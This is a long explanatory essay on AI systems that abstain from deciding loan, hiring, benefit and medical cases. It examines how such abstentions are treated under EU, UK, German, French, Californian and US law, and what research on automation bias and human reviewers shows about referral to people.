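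A 40% error rate on a yes-or-no question leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a person with extra information might well do better on the withheld cases. But that person's decision could be just as arbitrary as the model's, since another loan officer might have decided the same file differently. Developers can measure arbitrariness in models by training 101 of them in an afternoon and counting their votes, but no lender shows one application to 101 loan officers. Referring these cases to a person may therefore only make the arbitrariness harder to see.

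### When the fact lies in the future

A tumour is already malignant or benign when the doctor looks at it, but a borrower has neither repaid nor defaulted when the lender decides, and a prisoner who applies for release has yet to either reoffend or stay out of trouble. If an unknown outcome were enough reason to abstain, a lending system would have to abstain on every application.

The lender needs a good estimate of the chance of default, which it can compare with its costs. A loan officer can improve the estimate by learning something the model lacks, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close, but she cannot learn about a divorce or an illness that hasn't happened yet.

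She can, however, change the decision she has to make. A smaller loan or a guarantor would reduce the loss if the borrower defaulted, even if the chance of default stayed the same. A system that can only answer "approve" or "reject" doesn't have that option.

### When people disagree about the standard

Suppose two hiring managers assess the same interview answer. One thinks it is concise and the other thinks it is thin. They agree on what the candidate said but disagree about what a good answer is. A model that learned from both managers' past decisions might give the candidate a 50% chance of success, and no one could tell from that number alone whether it came from this kind of disagreement or from ambiguous evidence.

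Xu ran into this problem when checking the dataset. Two reviewers labelled 20 claims using the same written instructions and gave the same label to only ten. One reviewer identified three claims whose evidence should be left as conflicting and the other identified two, with no overlap. In a separate pass, one person read the claims without the evidence and judged nine of the 20 too vague to be true or false. Four of these used a word such as "secure", "unfair" or "life-saving" without any criterion for it. Twenty claims are too few to estimate how common this is, but the result weakens Xu's main finding, because the rates at which models pick a side depend on a "conflicting" label that the two reviewers could not apply consistently.

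If there is no agreed answer, a human reviewer cannot be more accurate than a machine. She can choose a standard and explain the choice, if her employer has given her that authority. Choosing it once for all candidates would be fairer. If the system refers such cases one at a time to whichever manager is free, the outcome depends on which manager that is, and the company may never notice that it has no standard.

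### What an abstention can explain

A reviewer could handle a referred file better if she knew which of these problems caused the abstention. According to Schuster, how much she can find out from the system depends partly on its design. With attached abstention, the direct explanation is that confidence was below the threshold. Someone could infer more from the prediction itself, for instance that a dog's head looks like a Husky's and its tail like a Retriever's, but the system didn't learn any connection between those features and abstaining.

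A merged system does learn such a connection, so the tools that explain its other answers can also explain its abstentions. Schuster describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels of a tenth of their training pictures and added a smudge to each of them. The system learned to abstain on pictures with the smudge, and the smudge was highlighted on a heat map showing which parts of the picture mattered most. When the researchers instead scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures, the heat map highlighted the monkeys' features.

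The heat map is more informative than a confidence score, but it is still incomplete. It shows that the system abstained because there was a monkey in the picture, but not that the labels for monkeys were wrong. A developer would need to know that to repair the system, and an ombudsman would need to know it to decide whose fault the abstention was. For outliers, Schuster considers the explanation trivial, since one can always say that the case is unlike the training data. But a loan officer might find it quite useful, because she learns from it that the lender has little experience with such applicants.

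Schuster also uses the two designs to ask whether a machine can suspend judgment as a person does. Someone who suspends judgment about a tumour is responding to the question of whether it is malignant. An attached system that checks its predictions afterwards has already answered that question and abstains in response to another: whether its answer is certain enough. A merged system responds to the original question, so Schuster thinks it comes closer to suspended judgment. It comes closest when it learns to abstain through a small penalty. If developers instead label some training examples "abstain", abstention becomes another listed answer.

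Her comparison also covers the reasons for suspending judgment. Sometimes people have a positive reason to suspend, as with a ticket in a fair lottery, and sometimes they suspend only because the evidence favours neither answer. Schuster places outliers in the first group and ambiguity in the second. Loans are harder to place, because a default that depends on chance resembles the lottery ticket, but a classifier would treat it as ordinary ambiguity.

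For accountability, whether an auditor can check a design afterwards may matter more than whether it resembles human judgment. Attached abstention has an advantage here. If the lender keeps the discarded predictions, an auditor who later learns the outcomes can compare those predictions with the officers' decisions.

### Courts decide without knowing

A judge who faces any of these problems still has to give judgment. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. Many other legal systems forbid judges to use unclear law as a reason not to decide.

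International law is less settled on whether a court may declare *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), a finding that the law gives no answer. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, partly because she thought non liquet had no place in the Court's case law. Those who accept such findings reply that judges who fill a gap in the law impose rules that states never agreed to. The opinion is a weak precedent for leaving a dispute undecided, because an advisory opinion has no parties waiting for a judgment.

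Unclear law resembles disagreement about the standard. When the facts are unclear, courts rely on the burden of proof, a rule about which side loses if a fact remains unproved. The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case. The trial judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse had taken place, as the later judgment in *Re S-B (Children)* recounts. The Lords unanimously rejected the argument that a "real possibility" of abuse was enough. Lord Hoffmann said a court must find that a disputed fact either happened or did not: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, the court treats it as not having happened. A Supreme Court press summary in The National Archives describes it as settled law that the required standard is the balance of probabilities.

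Courts treat future events differently. *Re S-B* explains that the likelihood of harm needed to justify protecting a child depends on how grave the harm would be. Immediate action can be justified at a lower probability if the child may be killed than if the child may miss school. This is close to Chow's reasoning about costs. But under *In re B*, an allegation that the court has not found true cannot support a prediction of the same kind of harm. A statistical model has no such rule unless its designers add one, and it may give some weight to an unproved allegation.

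One objection to abstention is that a lender should have to decide even when its software can't predict whether someone will repay, just as a judge has to make a finding even when unable to tell whether a parent hurt a child. On this view, not knowing the answer is never by itself a legal reason to leave a case undecided.

The objection is persuasive about courts, but not about everyone who contributes to a court's decision. A medical witness may testify that she cannot tell what caused a bruise, and the judge is better off with that answer than with a guess. A system that abstains can play a similar role, as long as somebody with the power to decide receives the case. The comparison fails if nobody does, as with the lender that lets deferred files lapse after thirty days.

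A court applies the burden of proof after both sides have had a chance to bring evidence, which is partly why it is fair to treat an unproved fact as false. A hiring system that rejected a candidate for not mentioning software tests would be applying a similar rule without having asked her about them. Missing evidence is therefore a good reason to postpone a decision and ask for more. If the candidate has nothing to add, the employer still has to choose and needs a rule for doing so.

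The objection is strongest for default and reoffending, because waiting before deciding cannot reveal the outcome. A lender could follow the courts and settle in advance who bears the risk, for instance by approving every applicant unless the evidence shows that default is more likely than not. Its system could apply that rule without ever abstaining. The rule would be cruder than a good loan officer's judgment, and expensive if defaults cost much more than lost business, but an applicant could read it and dispute it. Unlike a judge, a bank or benefits office has no duty to decide merely because somebody has applied, so whether it must decide depends on the law that governs it.

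## When declining to decide is itself a decision in law

The law often gives people a right to reasons, a review or an appeal, but usually only after somebody has made a decision about them. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, the 200 whom the software rejected can point to a decision, but the 100 whose files came back marked "no decision" may not be able to. That depends on the wording of each rule and on what the lender does with the marked files.

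### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

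The GDPR does not define "decision", so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to interpret the word in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

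The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The significance of the score's effect depended on how lenders used it, and the German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. Because lenders drew strongly on the score, calculating it was itself an automated decision.

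The Court was worried that OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't have the necessary information. The ruling didn't make credit scoring unlawful, but SCHUFA now needed to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

How strongly a lender must draw on a score is still debatable. A commentary published on Mondaq, a legal articles site, raises the question of what this requirement means in practice.

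### Applying the judgment to a "no decision" flag

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a company that produced a score, so it does not settle whether an abstention, which gives no answer, is a decision. Its reasoning applies most easily when an abstention works as a rejection. Suppose a scoring company returns "no decision" for 100 applicants, and the lender's staff turn down 96 of them without looking any further. The company generated that result automatically from personal data, and it almost always led to refusal. It would be strange if the company could avoid Article 22 by returning "no decision" instead of a low score.

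Suppose instead that the officers read all 100 files, telephone some employers and approve 55 of the loans. Their decisions are not solely automated, because the officers determined the outcomes and the flag determined only who would read the files. The flag would count as a decision only if the referral itself significantly affected the applicant. A week's delay to a car loan probably would not, but a month's delay that made her lose a house might.

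Many real cases would fall between these two. If the officers reject 75 of the 100, the rate alone doesn't show that they relied on the flag, because the applications may have been weak. A regulator could find out by giving the same files to officers who don't know about the flag. If those officers reject 70, the flag made little difference, but if they reject only 30, the lender's staff are treating "no decision" as bad news about the applicant.

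A lender could object that an abstention does not evaluate anyone. Recital 71 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble describes the decisions covered by Article 22 as "evaluating personal aspects" of a person. The objection is fairly strong if Fannie Mae's system returns "Out of Scope" because it does not support the type of mortgage. It is weaker if a system abstains because the applicant's income is irregular, which is a fact about her. Article 22 also weakens the objection because it applies to automated processing in general and mentions profiling only as one form of it.

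The 200 automatic rejections are decisions under Article 22, since Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the lender relies on the contract exception, each of those applicants can ask for a person to intervene. A referred applicant whose officer decides badly has no such right under Article 22, because a person has already decided. She may therefore have fewer rights than if the machine had rejected her. That is reasonable if the officer gave her file proper attention, but hard to defend if the officer merely followed the flag.

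EU consumer credit law avoids this problem. Under Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can obtain an explanation and a review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person took the final decision. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages, so the home buyer in the example would still depend on Article 22.

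### What the organisation must explain

A person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

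That suggestion would suit abstentions well. A lender could tell an applicant that the system was 84% confident and the threshold was 90%, which would be accurate but of little use to her. Learning that the system could have reached an answer with a second year of accounts would help her more. The lender can give this kind of explanation only if it has tested how the system responds to additional evidence.

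The judgment may also affect predictions that a system withholds. According to a second commentary on Mondaq, the explanation must cover any discrepancy between the actual profiling result and the one the company communicated. If an abstention were an Article 22 decision, the applicant could argue that a proper explanation must include the prediction the system withheld from the loan officer. The applicant could not argue this if the officer's decision were the only one that counted.

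A company cannot refuse an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the company's interests against the customer's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### The proposed change to Article 22

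In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would state when automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

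The Commission's proposed wording matters particularly for systems that abstain, because it would remove an argument available to the applicants they reject. A lender that refers 100 applications to its staff has shown that people can decide loan applications, so an applicant whom the software rejected could otherwise argue that automation was not "necessary" in her case either.

Member states seem to have resisted the change. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted that it appeared to have been dropped from a draft under discussion in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules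 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a new text.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D:

- *Article 22A* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.
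- *Article 22B* keeps a restriction on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- *Article 22C* requires safeguards for other significant automated decisions. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- *Article 22D* allows the government to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

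Sargeant and colleagues explain that, as a result, most automated credit decisions are now allowed by default. The Act also narrowed the right to information about the logic involved, which now applies only to decisions under Article 22C. An applicant therefore loses both the safeguards and this right if an officer was meaningfully involved in the decision.

The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, because the CJEU gave it after the Brexit transition ended, but those courts may take it into account. A UK court could reach much the same result by asking whether an officer who always follows a flag is meaningfully involved. The table shows how the two sets of rules probably apply to the lender, assuming it uses no sensitive data.

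| What happens | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects the applicant | Automated decision, lawful only under an exception | Automated decision, lawful with safeguards |
| The software abstains, and an officer studies the file and decides | Not solely automated | Not solely automated |
| The software abstains, and an officer rejects because of the flag | Probably an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
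| The software is confident, and an officer signs without reading | Probably an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
| The software abstains, and nobody acts | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Sargeant and colleagues' main argument about data protection concerns the fourth row. In the arrangement they study, an officer decides every application but sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident. She decides the uncertain cases unaided, which may well count as meaningful involvement. But if she routinely approves the confident predictions, those decisions are in substance automated. Abstention then moves the rubber-stamping problem to the confident cases without solving it.

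If a signature counts as human involvement, the lender avoids the Article 22C safeguards, so it has a legal reason not to require more than a signature from the officer. Sargeant and colleagues think that selective friction, which shows the officer an uncertain prediction with a warning, is better designed for informed judgment, but they acknowledge that it could also become just a compliance device. They think the scope of the safeguards will remain uncertain until meaningful involvement is defined or interpreted.

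The risk they describe is real, but it is difficult to prove in a particular office. In the earlier example, the software decided 800 applications and got 24 wrong. An officer who checked all 800 and corrected exactly those errors would agree with the software 97% of the time. Another officer could reach the same rate by changing 24 decisions at random and signing the rest. A regulator would need other evidence, such as how long officers spend on each file or whether they notice planted errors.

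Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, whether the officer agreed, and why. They consider a requirement to give reasons the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though they say researchers still need to study which records improve decisions. Reasons would at least give an ombudsman something to question, as long as officers don't use the same wording in every case.

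### Laws that assign cases to people

Some laws specify which cases a machine may decide, which avoids the question of whether human involvement was meaningful. In Germany, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows tax offices to issue assessments entirely automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by explaining an unusual circumstance in the field of the tax return meant for that purpose, and an official must then deal with it.

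Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use risk management systems to pick out cases that need further investigation, subject to four conditions. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full, officials must examine the matters that the system flags, officials must be able to select cases on their own initiative, and the authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its purpose.

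The random selection can catch confident errors, which confidence thresholds never send to a person. If a German tax office's software misreads a certain kind of pension with high confidence, a random check has some chance of finding the mistake. The lender could do the same by having its officers examine 20 of its 900 decided cases at random each month. Outsiders can't easily verify how the German rule is applied, because the law doesn't specify how many random cases are enough and forbids publishing details about the systems if that could endanger the even and lawful collection of taxes. A taxpayer who knew which deductions triggered a check could stay just below the limit.

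An automatic assessment has the same legal effect as one by an official, and the taxpayer can object to it. Selecting a case for an official does not determine anybody's tax, so there is no assessment to challenge yet. The selection is also not always an abstention in the sense used here, because the law requires an official to look at any return on which the taxpayer has filled in the special field, even if the software could calculate the tax.

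As a general rule, German public authorities may fully automate an administrative decision only if legislation allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act). An authority has discretion when the law allows it to do something, such as grant an exemption, but does not require it to. It has a margin of assessment when it applies a vague standard and the courts largely accept its judgment, as with some examination grades.

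Section 35a does not allow a model to make a discretionary decision, even if it can predict with 99% confidence how officials would use their discretion. The rule protects the applicant's chance to persuade an official to make an exception, which she would lose even if the model predicted the usual outcome accurately. But the section applies only to fully automated decisions. It does not prevent software from recommending a rejection for an official to sign, which again raises the question of whether the official is merely rubber-stamping it.

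The rule for social benefits, Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, is more permissive. It allows automatic decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not mention discretion. Both laws require authorities to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss. A claimant who writes that her former employer misreported her wages is therefore entitled to have an official or a system consider this, even if the software gives its answer a high confidence score.

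California's SB 1120, a 2024 health insurance law, limits the outcomes software can produce when insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer can still design software that approves straightforward requests and refers the rest to a professional.

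This resembles the FHA's rule that lenders may not reject a borrower solely because of its scorecard, but the word "delay" goes further. Suppose the software abstains because it is uncertain whether a scan is necessary, and the request then waits three weeks for a physician. The insurer would blame a staff shortage. The patient could reply that the software stopped a request it would otherwise have approved the same day. A court might accept her argument if abstentions regularly had this effect, though the legislature almost certainly did not mean to ban prompt referrals to a physician.

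California's rules on these reviews also cover an insurer that cannot decide in time. When the legislature passed SB 1120, an insurer had five business days to decide an ordinary request once it had the necessary information, and 72 hours for an urgent one. If it would miss the deadline because it needed more information, another test or an expert's opinion, it had to say so in writing, specify what was missing and give an expected decision date. The insurer owed the patient this explanation even if she couldn't show that it had made a decision.

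SB 1120 does not cover refusals that involve no judgment of medical necessity, such as when software rejects a claim because the policy has lapsed. A physician can also sign a denial too quickly, and proving that she had not considered the patient's circumstances would require evidence about how she worked.

### A year in the queue

Suppose a self-employed woman applies for a disability pension. The software abstains because her earnings are irregular, her file joins a queue for manual review, and a year later nobody has opened it. In Britain, a benefit claimant can appeal to a tribunal only against a decision, and she hasn't received one.

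She might argue under Article 22 that the flag was an automated decision, because it left her without income for a year. That argument would be hard to win on, because the main safeguard is a right to human intervention, and she has been waiting for a person all along. An ordinary request for her personal data could be more useful, since the office normally has a month to answer and the file may show the date the software abstained.

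Many countries have a separate remedy for official inaction. In Germany, an applicant can sue in the social courts six months after applying if the office had no sufficient reason for failing to decide. In the general administrative courts, the usual period is three months. If the office does have a sufficient reason, the court pauses the case and sets a deadline. An AI system's abstention might justify a few weeks' delay to collect further accounts, but it would hardly justify leaving the file unopened.

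English courts can also order a public authority to decide, but they don't apply a fixed period. In *FH* (2007), the High Court rejected claims by people who had waited years for decisions on their immigration status. It held that such claims would rarely succeed if the authority had a reasonable system for dealing with its backlog. The pension office could rely on that reasoning if it worked through its files in order. It would have more difficulty if the software queued uncertain cases and the office assigned no staff to them.

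American federal courts can compel a federal agency to take action that it has "unreasonably delayed". They consider, among other things, whether human health and welfare are at stake and whether ordering the agency to act would take resources from other priorities. The effect on other priorities may count against the claimant, because moving her to the front of the queue would make somebody else wait longer.

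French law often makes a lawsuit over delay unnecessary by treating silence as a decision. An authority's silence for two months generally counts as acceptance, although in many exceptions it counts as rejection. Even a deemed rejection would help the woman with the disability claim, because she could challenge it. The rule also makes abstention risky for the authority, which may accidentally grant an application by leaving it in a queue.

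These remedies mostly apply to public authorities, but a private lender may have a deadline too. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it approves the application, rejects it or is making a counteroffer. If the application is incomplete, the lender can instead send a notice that specifies the missing information and sets a reasonable deadline for providing it. The rule has no option for an application that the software could not classify. A lender that lets deferred files lapse after 30 days without telling anybody would break the rule. If it rejected the applicants instead, it would have to give specific reasons with the rejection or on request, and "our software returned no decision" would presumably not be specific enough.

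A job candidate has much less protection. Employers generally have no duty to answer every application, so a candidate whose interview the system deferred may never receive a decision or learn that she was in a queue.

A court that can order a decision often can't order a particular result. A pension office facing many such orders could hire more officials, or it could lower the software's confidence threshold so that the software decided cases it had abstained on. Lowering the threshold would give the claimant a decision she could appeal, but that decision might be the kind of guess that abstention was meant to prevent.

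## What authority the person who receives the case has

When a system refers a loan application to an officer, the lender has to give her the power to approve or reject it. This power is her *formal authority*, and a job title and a login are enough to confer it. *Effective authority* is the practical ability to decide the case on its merits. An officer has it only if she also has the competence to judge such cases, enough time, the relevant information, and the freedom to depart from the system's recommendation.

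### Two officers with the same job title

Anna and Ben both decide referred applications for the same lender. Anna has an hour for each file and can read the applicant's letters, call an employer, ask for another year of accounts or offer a smaller loan. Ben has three minutes for each file, a one-page summary and a target of 140 files a day.

One application comes from a self-employed translator whose income halved two years ago. Anna reads in the file that the translator was on parental leave that year, and checks that the translator's clients have come back. Ben's summary shows only the fall in income. Rejecting the application is safer for him, because a default would count against him, but nobody would find out if he had rejected someone who would have repaid. The lender's records would show a decision by an authorised officer in both cases, although the summary and the target largely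 determined Ben's decision.

An hour would not help Ben much if he still had only the same page to look at. The full file would not help him either if his manager questioned every approval he gave after the software abstained. How much an officer needs also depends on the case, and three minutes may be plenty if the only problem is an illegible payslip.

A person with effective authority can still make a wrong decision. Anna may be wrong about the translator, but she can explain to an ombudsman why she decided as she did, whereas Ben could only point to the summary.

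### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for equipping the people who receive these cases between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits.

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, concerns design. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

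Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's business guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The Act also requires deployers to give these people the necessary support.

For a referral, Article 14 would presumably require the provider to explain what "no decision" means, since the officer has to interpret an abstention as an output. The officer should at least know that it is not a negative finding about the applicant. Under Article 26, a regulator could argue that three minutes and a summary leave Ben without the necessary support, even if he has completed every training course. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, so the lender could dispute this.

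These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How adding a person can create new failures

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn lawmakers against assuming that splitting work between people and machines gives each kind of case to whoever handles it best, as abstention seems to do. They call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and what "Machines Are Better At", which began with a 1951 report on air traffic control.

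They accept that the lists contain some truth. Software is fast and consistent but often fails on unusual cases, while people are flexible but slow and inconsistent. But it is a mistake to assume that combining them will give the strengths of both. Adding a person changes how both she and the machine work, and the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. People may approve outputs without checking them, lose skills they no longer practise, or overrule the machine in biased ways.

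The captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain stopped trusting a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode as a precaution. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let crew members transfer control of the steering without realising it. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

A person can have formal authority to overrule an algorithm but little freedom to do so. Many American states, for example, require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind it says that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

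Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down and bearing liability. Ben can slow the process down and be blamed if something goes wrong, but he can't correct many errors. Lawmakers should then regulate the whole arrangement. American rules already do this for some medical devices by requiring manufacturers to show that the intended users can operate them effectively. A lender could do something similar by testing its officers on old referred files under their normal workload.

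The accidents that Crootof and colleagues describe show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in an office. They also acknowledge that making a person effective may not be worthwhile. They criticize the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which would not have required deployers to train the people who oversaw a system. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this criticism, but their worry about fatigue and workload still seems justified.

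### What the reviewer sees

A lender has four main choices about what to show a loan officer when its software is uncertain. It can give her the file with no sign that the software abstained, tell her that it abstained, show her the withheld prediction, or show her the prediction with a warning, an approach called selective friction.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of each. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model would have deferred to a human, 20 under each kind of message. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

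| What participants saw with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both messages | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Seeing the model's prediction harmed their performance. For photographs without a deferral notice, it raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. When the model was right, people often gave the same answer without seeing its prediction, so seeing it could help less.

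The size of this harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. They picked them so that the model was right on half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that rate, the average loss from showing predictions without a notice would fall from 1.8 points to less than one. If the model were right more than about 63% of the time, showing the prediction would help. The lender's system in the earlier example would have been right on 75% of the files it referred, so hiding its predictions might do more harm than good. But people may not react to credit predictions as they do to predictions about zebras, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

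In a later experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*) gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians decided three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld some predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

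The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its normal level, but clinicians still omitted necessary treatments significantly more often than they did without AI. Overall accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly different from the 62% without AI.

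All the clinicians in the second group had confirmed that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or the visible predictions may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and these two groups also differed in age and profession.

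Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no working system could do. A real system would withhold many correct predictions and show some confident errors, so the benefit of withholding could be smaller. The experiment still shows that people may decide differently after an abstention than they would with no machine at all. A lender that calculates the benefit of referral from decisions its officers made before the software arrived is assuming that they would decide the same way after an abstention.

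Neither experiment properly tests selective friction. Bondi and colleagues come closest by showing participants both messages. Participants did slightly better with both than with no message, but worse than with the deferral notice alone. They received only a short introduction, whereas Sargeant and colleagues assume that the person has learned why uncertainty matters. Sargeant and colleagues argue that even an uncertain prediction can contain useful information, but leave open whether friction improves decisions in practice.

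In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if the scores came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have limited means of evaluating such a tool and the score may influence them anyway. A yellow flag on a loan application could have the same weakness, especially if an officer sees dozens a day.

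### When people overrule the machine

The freedom to override a machine's output is useful only if the person overrides it in the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges often overrode it.

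Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the roughly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just because they released more people.

On average, the overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice.

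Sargeant and colleagues cite these findings as evidence about lenders, but the study was about judges. The judges also overrode recommendations for defendants who looked clearly low-risk or high-risk, so the findings aren't specific to abstention. Loan officers might do better on files where the software is uncertain, because overriding it there would lose less accuracy.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Extra information therefore helped some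 judges and misled others. A lender that wants good reviewers would need to measure how well its officers decide, since seniority may be a poor guide to this.

Judges also appear to consider how a mistake would affect them. The economist Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) similarly describes how adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

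When the software abstains, the officer has no recommendation to cite in her defence if she approves the loan and the borrower defaults. She might therefore reject applicants she would have approved if the software had recommended approval, though none of these studies tested that.

### Workload and receiving only hard cases

Abstention can greatly reduce people's workload. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the number of photographs people have to check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the time needed from 302 hours to at most three. An employer could use some of the saved time to let reviewers study each case properly.

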